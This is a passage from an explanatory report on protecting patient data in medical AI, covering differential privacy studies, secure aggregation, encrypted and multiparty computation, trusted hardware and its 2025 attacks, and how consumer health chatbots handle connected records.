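Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one "record", and developers choose what counts as a record. If each X-ray is a record and epsilon is 1, the guarantee for a patient with ten X-rays may weaken to an epsilon of 10. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a method for training medical chatbots, by default protects one training example from a doctor–patient dialogue, but acknowledges that healthcare may require protecting everything from one patient. A guarantee could also hide whether a whole hospital took part, but this would need far more noise.

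Who adds the noise affects both the accuracy of the total and how much the hospitals have to trust the aggregator. With *central* noise, the aggregator collects exact results and adds noise to the total, so the hospitals have to trust it with those results. With *local* noise, each hospital adds its own before sending anything. If three hospitals each add noise to a count with an epsilon of 0.5, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 4.9, compared with 2.8 if the aggregator adds noise once. Secure aggregation can give hospitals most of the accuracy of central noise without showing the aggregator their individual results.

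The same training can have different epsilons depending on where privacy is measured. Cyffers shows that if 100 participants each add noise, an epsilon of 10 for what each one sends corresponds to roughly 1 for the combined model. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted privacy claims to state the unit protected and the deployment model as well as the epsilon.

### Lung cancer in Toulouse, Reims and Foch

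Three French hospitals tried local noise on real patient data. In *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research*, Ryffel, Créquit and colleagues (2025) examined whether treatment for metastatic non-small cell lung cancer changed after the first wave of COVID-19. They knew of no earlier real-world study that combined federated statistics with differential privacy.

The study used DataSHIELD, open-source software that sends statistical commands to each hospital's server and returns only summaries. Each hospital decides who may use which data and functions. DataSHIELD also blocks arbitrary code and results based on very few patients. Arkhn, the French company where the lead author worked, managed the central server that combined the summaries.

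Toulouse and Reims each contributed 50 patients and Foch 49. Of these, 75 started treatment before the first wave and 74 after it. The researchers compared how long the first treatment lasted and whether the disease progressed within two years, counting a second line of treatment or death as progression. A doctor visited every hospital to make sure they all defined and coded the data the same way.

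The team wrote a package, dsPrivacy, that added Laplace noise at each hospital. Epsilon values close to 1 made the results unusable. The researchers settled on 5 for simple statistics and 60 for *t*-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

| Result | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who progressed, before the first wave | 63 of 75 | 63 of 75 |
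| Patients who progressed, after it | 55 of 74 | 55 of 73 |
| P value for progression | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Average first treatment, before | 180 days | 190 days |
| Average first treatment, after | 255 days | 287 days |
| P value for treatment length | 0.09 | 0.051 |

The counts hardly moved because one patient can change a count by only 1. Averages are more sensitive. If treatment can last up to 1,000 days, one patient in a group of 25 can shift the average by 40 days, so the hospital has to add much more noise. The gap between the two periods grew from 75 to 98 days, and the P value fell almost to 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Different random noise might well have pushed it below that threshold.

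Ryffel and colleagues report that they reached identical conclusions with and without noise. This is true of the simple comparisons, which identified type of treatment as the only factor to adjust for in both cases. But they ran the adjusted analyses, which found no significant difference in treatment length or progression, only without noise. They judged private versions of these regression models too complex to build with a moderate privacy budget.

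The privacy guarantee was also very weak. At an epsilon of 60, the cap on an observer's certainty is practically 100%, and the privacy budgets for comparing the two periods add up to about 155. The researchers say they put usefulness first because the study already complied with French rules without noise. They suggest using about 1,000 patients per hospital for the most demanding statistics, adding noise centrally with secure aggregation, and tracking the budget with more efficient methods.

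The study is good evidence that hospitals can answer researchers' questions without handing over records, but only weak evidence that strong differential privacy works in small studies.

### The cost in images, notes and language models

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, trained models from scratch on three datasets. RadImageNet has 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, HAM10000 has about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and the liver dataset has 131 CT scans. The first three rows of the table below give their results. The Matthews coefficient is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

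| Task and measure | No noise | Epsilon of 6 to 9 | Epsilon of 0.7 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet diagnosis (Matthews coefficient) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Skin lesions needing urgent treatment (Matthews coefficient) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Outlining liver tumours (Dice score) | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chest X-rays, starting from a model of everyday photographs (AUC) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
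| Chest X-rays, starting from a model of other chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Diagnosis codes from discharge summaries (F1 score) | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The two chest X-ray rows come from *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026). Starting from a model already trained on chest X-rays cut the loss from 12 points to 4 at an epsilon of about 8. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), the kind of images used for pretraining also mattered more than model size, though differences in training settings may explain part of the effect. However, noise added later does not protect the patients whose X-rays were used to train the starting model.

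The effect of added noise on accuracy varies widely between studies. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies and found that imaging models usually stayed close to their normal accuracy with an epsilon between 5 and 10, but many did much worse with an epsilon around 1. A model for tabular patient data fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.92 with an epsilon of 10, and to 0.70 with an epsilon of 1. By contrast, *Safeguarding biomedical AI* cites a federated breast cancer model that reached 96.1% accuracy with an epsilon of about 1.9, compared with 96.0% for a centralised model without noise.

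Clinical notes are much harder. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) tested models that assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The table shows the best private results. (An F1 score combines the share of correct codes that a model finds with the share of its assigned codes that are correct.) At an epsilon of 6, the best method was to train two larger models privately, then use their output to teach a smaller one. Training on privately generated synthetic notes worked worst at that epsilon, and raising epsilon barely improved the results.

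The membership attack in this study reached an AUC of only 0.57 without noise and about 0.50 with it. Both figures are averages, and some patients may be highly exposed, so the small difference doesn't establish that the benefit was too small to justify such a large loss.

Google has trained a language model entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model, which has a billion weights and an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Its developers detected no memorised text, whereas every comparable Gemma model trained without noise had memorised some. But the model answered only 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, against 40% for a Gemma 3 model of similar size. Its developers put its overall performance roughly five years behind models trained without noise.

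A privately trained model may also generate false statements instead of omitting facts it hasn't learned. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles about AI topics that it could have learned about only from this training. Without noise, 37.7% of the claims in its articles were correct. With noise, this fell to 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8, the latter slightly below the 32.9% it had scored before fine-tuning. Privately trained models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data. This test used encyclopaedia articles, but a hospital should expect similar trouble with a drug reaction that only two or three patients' notes mention.

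### Rare patients lose the most

Differential privacy protects patients with unusual records by limiting what a model can learn from them. Suppose training clips each patient's contribution to a weight's update at 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the total. A thousand patients with pneumonia can together change the total by up to 1,000, far more than the noise. Three patients with a rare lung disease can change it by at most 3, so the model may fail to recognise the disease in later patients.

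The liver scan results fit this pattern. At an epsilon of 8, the model still outlined the liver fairly well (a Dice score of 0.75) but almost entirely missed the much smaller tumours. Dufour and Duncan also found that their private models generally did worse on rarer diagnosis codes.

Much less is known about whether noise affects some demographic groups more than others. Mohammadi and colleagues found only five studies that checked. Results varied by task, and in a study of speech disorders, noise did more harm to some age groups. Most of the five looked only at age and sex, so they couldn't have detected a problem affecting, say, older Black women.

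### Is a very large epsilon better than nothing?

Ziller and colleagues simulated a malicious server in federated learning that could choose the network and make each hospital train on one image at a time. Without noise, the server reconstructed nearly every image. With noise set to an epsilon of a billion, a very weak formal guarantee, it reconstructed none, and on the two smaller datasets the models did about as well as those trained without noise. The researchers therefore call it negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

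At that level, the formal guarantee gives no protection against an attacker who already has the target image, because the theoretical limit on successful reconstruction was 100%. Even at an epsilon of 20, the limit was 22% for the skin photographs and 74% for the liver scans. Ziller and colleagues argue that such an attacker is unrealistic, because someone who has the image doesn't need to reconstruct it. They also warn that future attacks may come closer to the theoretical limit, and that their results don't justify arbitrarily large epsilons.

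Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, object that a formal guarantee is meant to make such tests unnecessary. They call the guarantee "mostly void" when epsilon is large, and developers then have to measure the risk by experiment anyway. They prefer improved versions of *k-anonymity*, which makes each person indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. However, that method is for publishing tables of records, and can fail when someone combines two tables about the same people. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede that no other model handles repeated releases better than differential privacy.

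Cyffers replies that privacy risk is hard to judge under any method, and that a large epsilon can still be meaningful when there are many possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, a scheme that reports the true answer 75% of the time has an epsilon of about 1.1. For a choice among 3,790 emoji, reporting the true answer 75% of the time requires an epsilon of about 9.3. But this example also supports the critics, because an observer who began with a 1 in 3,790 chance of guessing the emoji is now 75% sure of it, and the larger epsilon correctly reflects how much more they have learned.

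A large epsilon sometimes exaggerates the risk. The US Census Bureau reported an epsilon of 19.61 for data from its 2020 census, which by itself guarantees almost no protection. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the epsilon's size comes from converting a more precise guarantee into a single epsilon and delta. For an attacker who accepts a 1% rate of false alarms, the original guarantee is as strong as a pure epsilon of about 4.25. Such an attacker could still detect a difference in one person's record up to 70% of the time.

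Ziller and colleagues have the better case for adding noise, since a little of it stopped a powerful attack with almost no loss of model performance. But their critics are right to limit what a developer may claim afterwards, because blocking the reconstruction of an X-ray doesn't stop someone who already has the X-ray from finding out that it was in a cancer dataset. A hospital that can add only a little noise (a large epsilon) should still test how well membership attacks work on its most exposed patients.

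## Can a computer learn from records that its operator cannot read?

Yes, but the methods differ greatly in speed and in whom a hospital has to trust. *Secure aggregation* lets a server add up hospitals' model updates without access to any individual update, and takes little extra computing. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a cloud company calculate on encrypted records, but typically takes thousands of times longer than ordinary computing. *Secure multiparty computation* splits each record between several computers, whose operators must not conspire. *Trusted execution environments* run at almost normal speed in a protected part of a chip, but the hospital has to trust the chip's maker and, as attacks in 2025 showed, anyone who can open the server.

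### Adding up updates without seeing them

In the earlier example of federated averaging, three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records returned weights of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. If each hospital multiplies its weight by its share of the records, the contributions are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.30. The aggregator needs only their sum, 0.44, but an attacker trying to reconstruct a patient's record would want the separate numbers.

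Secure aggregation hides each hospital's values with *masks*. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts. In this example, hospitals 1 and 2 agree on 5, hospitals 1 and 3 on −2, and hospitals 2 and 3 on 7.

| Hospital | Contribution | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | + 5 − 2 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | − 5 + 7 | 2.12 |
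| 3 | 0.30 | + 2 − 7 | −4.70 |
| Sum | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |

These masks are too simple for real use, because whole numbers leave the decimals of 3.02 and 2.12 visible. Real protocols use large random masks and *modular arithmetic*, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Counted in hundredths, the contributions are 2, 12 and 30. If numbers wrap round at 100 and the masks are 61, 85 and 40, the hospitals send 48, 91 and 5. These add up to 144, which wraps round to 44. Each number by itself is equally consistent with any contribution from 0 to 99.

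*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes such a protocol, designed at Google for phones. Each pair of participants derives a shared seed from their public keys and expands it into a mask for every weight, so they don't have to exchange millions of random numbers. With 1,024 participants and about a million weights, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

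If hospital 3 loses its connection after agreeing on the masks, the other two numbers add up to 5.14 instead of 0.14, because the masks they share with hospital 3 no longer cancel. Each hospital therefore splits the secret behind its masks into shares beforehand and gives them to the others. If enough hospitals remain, the aggregator can use their shares of hospital 3's secret to remove the leftover masks.

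But hospital 3 may only have been slow. If its −4.70 arrives after the aggregator has rebuilt that hospital's masks, the aggregator can remove them and recover the 0.30. To prevent this, each participant in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol adds a second, private mask and shares that out among the others too. The others help the aggregator remove the pairwise masks of a hospital that dropped out, or the private mask of one that didn't, but never both for the same hospital.

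No protocol can protect hospital 3 if the other two tell the aggregator their contributions, since 0.44 − 0.02 − 0.12 = 0.30. Larger groups are safer, but a group that wants to survive more dropouts can withstand less collusion. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives the rule for the standard protocol as

N − D > T

where N is the number of participants, D is how many may drop out and T is how many may collude. Ten hospitals that want to survive three dropouts can withstand at most six colluders.

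Secure aggregation seems fast enough to be practical for hospitals. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) trained a small model to recognise abnormal recordings of brain activity. With ten simulated hospitals, the aggregation stage took a total of about 9 seconds over 100 rounds, or 26 seconds with safeguards against a server that misreports who is taking part. With 70 hospitals, it took 814 seconds under a protocol in which every pair shares a mask, but 49 seconds under one in which each hospital shares masks with only 11 others.

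The whole ten-hospital run took 56% longer than an unprotected one, and the protocol's calculations don't account for the extra time. The researchers didn't simulate dropouts or keep accuracy figures for the unprotected runs. In principle, accuracy should hardly change, because the masks cancel exactly and leave only rounding error.

*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says secure aggregation is often the most practical baseline for hospitals. Encrypting the connection does not replace it, because the aggregator decrypts each update on arrival. The paper also advises hospitals to agree in advance whether a round should continue, wait or restart when one of them drops out.

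### Calculating on encrypted numbers

A hospital wants a cloud company to add two patients' stays, of 3 and 5 days, without learning either number. It adds a secret 40 to the first and a secret 21 to the second, and sends 43 and 26. The company adds these and returns 69. The hospital subtracts 61, the sum of its secret numbers, and gets 8.

This toy scheme can't multiply, and it needs new secret numbers each time. Real homomorphic encryption uses one secret key for decryption and allows both addition and multiplication. *FESC* (2026), a system for querying models privately, defines it as

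Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) ≈ f(x)

In other words, encrypting x, calculating f on the encrypted version and decrypting the result gives about the same answer as calculating f directly.

Calculating with encrypted numbers is slow for two reasons. Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, and restoring that capacity, called *bootstrapping*, takes a lot of computing. Language models also use functions such as exponentials, which the scheme has to approximate with additions and multiplications. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 gives 1.22 for e^0.2, whose true value is about 1.2214, but the error grows quickly for larger x.

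It is now possible to query a small language model with encrypted text. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user holds the secret key and the server holds the model. The server's operator can see how long the text is but cannot read it. The system took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method that processed the same number of tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

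These times cover only reading the text, not writing an answer, and many discharge summaries are much longer than 100 words. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the rules. A dishonest server couldn't read the text, but it could run a different calculation and return a wrong answer.

Training is harder still. In *Felid* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with only two layers on encrypted text. A batch of 16 short texts took 651 seconds on a single H200, a newer NVIDIA chip, compared with 5,238 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. At that speed, one pass over 10,000 short notes would take almost five days. Encryption lowered the average score on three language tests from 0.750 to 0.746 in one version of the model and from 0.755 to 0.736 in another. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025)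 concluded that fully encrypted training required too much computation for large language models, and this is still true at Felid's speed.

Homomorphic encryption gives a single institution unusually strong control over the cloud company that hosts its records. In Felid, even the trained model stays encrypted, so the company can't keep a usable copy. The method suits a group of hospitals less well, because if they all use the same secret key, whoever holds it can read everyone's records.

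### Splitting a record between computers

Secure multiparty computation avoids a single key by giving each computer a random-looking piece of the data. The hospital can split the 3-day stay between two servers using numbers that wrap round at 100. It picks 62 at random for server A and gives 41 to server B, because 62 + 41 = 103, which wraps round to 3. It splits the 5-day stay into 91 and 14 in the same way. Server A adds 62 and 91 and gets 53 after wrapping round, and server B adds 41 and 14 and gets 55. The two results add up to 108, which wraps round to 8, the total number of days.

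Neither server's shares reveal anything about the patients on their own, but anyone who combines both sets can read every record. The protection therefore depends on keeping the servers under separate control. Two servers run by the same cloud company offer little protection from that company. If a French hospital and an American company each ran one, an American court order to the company would produce only random numbers.

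The servers can add numbers without contacting each other, but they have to communicate to multiply them. Multiplying 62 + 41 by 91 + 14 involves 62 × 14 and 41 × 91, and neither server has both numbers in either pair, so they have to exchange masked messages. Comparing two numbers takes even more messages. Because of these exchanges, a slow connection can delay the computation more than a slow chip.

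*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) shows how careful design can speed up predictions on secret data. Its system predicts how a drug will interact with a protein. With an older way of comparing numbers, keeping the drug, the protein and the model's weights secret would take 1,727 rounds of messages and 481 MB per prediction. The researchers reduced this to 37 rounds and about 0.5 MB by keeping only the drug secret, redesigning the model and using a newer way of comparing numbers. At 50 milliseconds per round, the waiting time would fall from 86 seconds to under 2. Drug companies could use this to test secret molecules, but a hospital would have to decide which parts of a patient's record it could leave unprotected.

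Large language models are still hard to run on records that the operator cannot read. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that use multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption or both. Since 2024, the largest model that anyone has run with full protection has had 13 billion weights, while the largest public models have over a trillion. For models of 7 to 13 billion weights, the fastest multiparty system took 23 to 38 seconds per token. These times exclude preparation, in which a trusted helper has to supply 255 to 419 GB of random key material for each query.

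For a model with 70 billion weights, the review projects that each token would take between about two minutes and several hours, roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times longer than normal. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines the two methods, is about 30,000 times slower than normal even for much smaller models. Rankings of these systems deserve little trust, however. Of 1,891 possible pairs, Das, Azad and Saxena found only one that researchers could compare directly, because the systems in the other pairs differed in what they protected, which overheads they counted, or how they were tested.

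### A protected area inside the chip

Trusted execution environments take a different approach. The computer decrypts the records and works on them normally, but in a part of the processor that its operator is not supposed to be able to read. A hospital that wants to run an AI tool on a rented machine would go through these steps:

1. The machine loads the tool into a protected area of memory. The processor encrypts this area with a key that stays inside the chip, which *isolates* it from the operating system and the cloud company's administrators.
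2. The processor calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it has approved.
4. If both are correct, the hospital releases the key that decrypts its X-rays, over a connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. The tool decrypts the X-rays, analyses them and sends back an encrypted result.

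Attestation lets a hospital control how its records are used as well as who can see them. For example, it could release the key only to a program that trains a lung cancer model. But the hash only identifies the program, so someone still has to read the code to find out whether it does anything else.

The loss of speed is usually small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protected H100 chips handled 4–8% less work when running language models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200, but 30–40% with unadapted standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes the overhead to extra copying between protected and unprotected memory, which matters less when the chip does more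 calculation per transfer. The protection doesn't reduce the chip's usable memory, so a hospital can still run the same large models.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the best-known consumer service of this kind, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, which could include a question about a long X-ray report. Apple requires that the data never be available to anyone but the user, "not even to Apple staff". The servers may use the data only to answer the request and must not keep it afterwards, even in logs or for debugging.

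Apple first ran Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in its own data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, it began extending the service to Google's data centres in 2026, using Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes that software for outside researchers to inspect. Google Cloud says the software on the host machines is open source.

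Google therefore runs the machines but should be unable to read the requests. Users still have to trust Apple to decide what software is acceptable, and they depend on outsiders to notice if Apple approves something harmful.

*PCC* (2024), an independent review by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that a promise to leave no trace can be kept when querying a model but not when training one.

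### The 2025 hardware attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server extracts secrets from its protected areas by attaching a small device to its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and says it takes about three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system. Two similar attacks a few weeks earlier worked only with an older type of memory.

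The TEE.fail attack affected current Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke attestation for NVIDIA's protected chips, which relies on those processors. A hospital could no longer be sure that a machine that passed attestation was protecting its records.

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its products are still not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no fix. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, and software countermeasures were likely to be expensive.

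This exclusion is a problem for medical records because the operator the hospital wants to shut out has physical access to the machines. The technology still helps protect against remote attackers, other customers and most of the cloud company's staff. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines in its service, and requires attestation backed by at least two independent vendors for sensitive components. These measures make it harder to slip in a tampered machine, but the data centre still needs locks and guards.

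### Choosing between them

| Method | Whom the hospital must trust | Slowdown | Model size | Medical use tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Enough other hospitals not to collude with the aggregator | About 9 seconds of aggregation over 100 rounds with ten sites | 60,034 weights in the EEG test | Brain recordings, with simulated hospitals |
| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever holds the key | 25 to 366 seconds to read 128 tokens | 8 billion weights for querying, two layers for training | None in the 2026 tests above, which used general text |
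| Multiparty computation | The servers' operators not to pool their shares | 23 to 38 seconds per token, plus preparation | Up to 13 billion weights | Predicting how drugs interact with proteins |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker, the software's author and anyone with physical access | 1–8% if well configured | Any model that fits on the hardware | Healthcare is a target, but the speed tests used general models |

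Hospitals that already use federated learning have little reason not to add secure aggregation, unless they need to inspect individual updates for errors or sabotage. Of these methods, only trusted execution environments are fast enough for routine queries to a large language model about a patient's record. Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation make more sense for small models, or where a hospital can wait for results and doesn't want to rely on a chipmaker.

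Methods that need less computation can be risky. Split learning, for example, sends a server the outputs of a network's first layers instead of the X-ray, but Das, Azad and Saxena cite an attack that reconstructed inputs from such outputs.

### What the result gives away

All four methods protect the calculation, but its result can still reveal private information. Someone who knows the HIV status of every patient except one can work out that patient's status from an exact count of HIV patients, even if the hospitals used secure aggregation and the masks worked.

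A language model that memorises doctors' notes can repeat them to its users, even if nobody, including the server operator, could read the notes during training. Hospitals can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. They add the noise inside the protected calculation so that nobody sees the exact result. The noise makes the model somewhat less accurate.

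## Who sees a record when an AI answers a question about it?

Whoever runs the AI can normally read the parts of the record that it uses. If a patient connects their records to a consumer chatbot, the chatbot is run by a technology company under its own terms. A hospital can hire a similar company under a contract that restricts it, or run a model on its own machines so that no outside company sees the record. It can also leave the record where it is and release only the facts needed to answer a question, although some versions of this are still proposals.

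### One question about an antibiotic

Suppose the patient who came back with a cough has a chest infection, and a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin. The patient already takes simvastatin for high cholesterol, and the two drugs together can cause severe muscle damage. The patient has connected their hospital records to a chatbot and asks whether the new drug conflicts with anything in their history. In a typical consumer service, the question takes this path:

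1. The patient authorises the connection by signing in to the hospital's portal. The hospital's system gives the service a *token*, a digital key that opens only what the patient has approved. So far, nobody new can read anything.
2. The service uses the token to retrieve the record through *FHIR*, a standard interface that divides records into items such as prescriptions, allergies and test results. An intermediary often collects these from several hospitals, and it may be able to read them too.
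3. The service may store a copy so that it doesn't have to fetch everything again. The chatbot company can read this copy even if it is encrypted, because the company holds the keys.
4. Software selects the passages that look relevant, such as the medication list and recent kidney tests.
5. The software combines these passages with the question in a *prompt*, the text that the model receives. The prompt is readable on the machines that run the model.
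6. The model answers that clarithromycin conflicts with simvastatin. Anyone who can read the answer now knows part of the record.
7. The service saves the question and answer in the chat history, and perhaps in separate logs for detecting abuse. Employees or contractors may review some of these.
8. If the patient later deletes the chat or disconnects the hospital, the company erases some of its copies. The hospital still has the original.

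### Five launches in ten weeks

Five companies launched consumer services of this kind between 7 January and 19 March 2026. *The Health AI Agent Rush* (Christakis, 2026) compares their published terms as they stood in late March.

| Service | Source of records | Training | Separation from other chats | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (OpenAI) | b.well, an intermediary | None on health conversations | Separate space and memory | No time limit published |
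| Claude for Healthcare (Anthropic) | HealthEx, an intermediary | None on health data | No separate space | No time limit published |
| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | HealthEx | None on health data | Separate space | No time limit published |
| Health AI (Amazon) | State health information exchanges | On "abstracted patterns" without identifying details | Separate page, but unclear for memory | No time limit published |
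| Perplexity Health | b.well | None on health data | Separate health memories | Fetches raw data on demand and doesn't keep it permanently |

Claude also keeps connected records out of its long-term memory, according to the trade outlet HLTH (2026), and users have to prove their identity with biometrics and a government ID.

All five companies encrypt health data in storage and in transit, which helps against outside attackers. None uses encryption that stops the company itself from reading the data, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to do. Christakis also found little detail about which employees could see health conversations, and warned that a single breach could expose records from many hospitals at once.

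Christakis counts all five companies as promising not to train on health data, but Amazon's terms let it use patterns in patients' questions, without their names, to improve its answers. Amazon gives questions about medication interactions as an example. Even the stricter promises usually refer to "foundation models", so they may still allow product analytics or statistics about large groups of patients.

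None of the services lets patients in Europe connect their medical records. Christakis attributes this to the GDPR's restrictions on health data, the EU's rules on medical devices and the AI Act, which may treat some of these tools as high-risk. A chatbot that works like a diagnostic tool might still fall under the device rules, even with a disclaimer that it isn't meant for diagnosis.

Christakis argues that the companies could still have offered Europeans the privacy features, such as separate memory and no training, for the health conversations they already have. This seems right, since promising to do less with a conversation creates no new legal obstacle.

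### How ChatGPT's terms changed

In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space for health information. The chatbot could bring information from ordinary chats into this space, but would never bring health information from it into ordinary chats. Only a small group of users had access.

OpenAI removed that separation on 23 July, when it began opening the service to all adult users in the US under the name Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate space. ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, for example to account for an allergy when it suggests a restaurant.

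At first, ChatGPT asked for permission each time it read a user's records, unless the user chose to always allow access. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The default is "Allow low-risk actions", which seems to let ChatGPT read the records without asking each time.

OpenAI also changed its promise about training. In July it said it would not train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's settings. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out training on the synced records, but allows OpenAI to use conversations that refer to them to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

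This leaves the patient with the antibiotic much less protected. OpenAI won't train on the stored medication list, but the relevant part of the list also appears in the conversation. To keep that part out of training, the patient has to check that model improvement is switched off.

Deletion takes several steps. When the patient disconnects a hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has mentioned stays in the chat history until the patient deletes those chats. If memory is on, ChatGPT may also have saved details as memories, which the patient has to find and delete too.

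### What changes outside HIPAA

When a patient sends a record to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally protects the hospital's original but not the chatbot's copy. For Health in ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't offer a *business associate agreement*, the contract that would make it a hospital's contractor under HIPAA. Protection for that copy comes from the company's own terms and state laws, such as the consumer health data laws in Washington and Nevada.

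Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at a US privacy group, warned in January that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026). OpenAI changed its promise about training ten months later.

Some consumer services market themselves as HIPAA-compliant. Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, lists Amazon's assistant and Verily Me, a Google sister company's app in which licensed clinicians review users' records. But a HIPAA-compliant service can still learn from patients in some ways, as Amazon's use of "abstracted patterns" shows.

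### A court can stop deletion

A court order may prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete a conversation. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. The order covered consumer conversations that users had deleted and temporary chats that OpenAI normally erases after 30 days.

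OpenAI's court-ordered duty to preserve new conversations ended in late September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from retaining their data. A hospital with such an agreement therefore had protection that a patient could not get by deleting a conversation.

The court first required OpenAI to preserve logs, and later to hand some over. Christakis notes that a judge upheld an order for the company to give the news organisations 20 million anonymised conversations. Even in an anonymised conversation, someone who describes a rare disease and a small town may be recognisable.

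The preservation order ended before ChatGPT could connect to medical records, so the order could only capture what users had typed or uploaded themselves. A similar order today could also capture conversations in which ChatGPT quotes a patient's hospital record.

### When the hospital hires the company

The doctor could ask an AI about the antibiotic before prescribing it. Since September 2026, hospitals that use ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for medical organisations, have been able to connect it to Epic, a widely used electronic record system. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering among the launch partners.

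Each doctor signs in with their own Epic account, and ChatGPT can retrieve only the records that doctor is already allowed to open. It can read notes, medications and test results, but it can't change the record, place orders or message patients, according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*. OpenAI still receives the relevant parts of the record, under a business associate agreement. It warns that the agreement may not cover every feature, even when the plugin is enabled.

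What OpenAI keeps depends on the product and the hospital's settings. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) sets the terms for hospitals that use its ordinary Enterprise product or build their own software on its models. Hospitals that build their own software must use one of two restricted settings for it. Under the stricter one, *zero data retention*, OpenAI neither saves prompts and answers to disk nor logs them for human review, as long as the hospital uses only eligible functions. In an Enterprise workspace, OpenAI keeps conversations for the term of the contract unless a user deletes them or the hospital chooses a shorter period.

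The guide also bars staff from using patient data with web search, which could send details to another company. It bars ChatGPT's memory feature too. The hospital is responsible for switching these features off and is liable if it doesn't.

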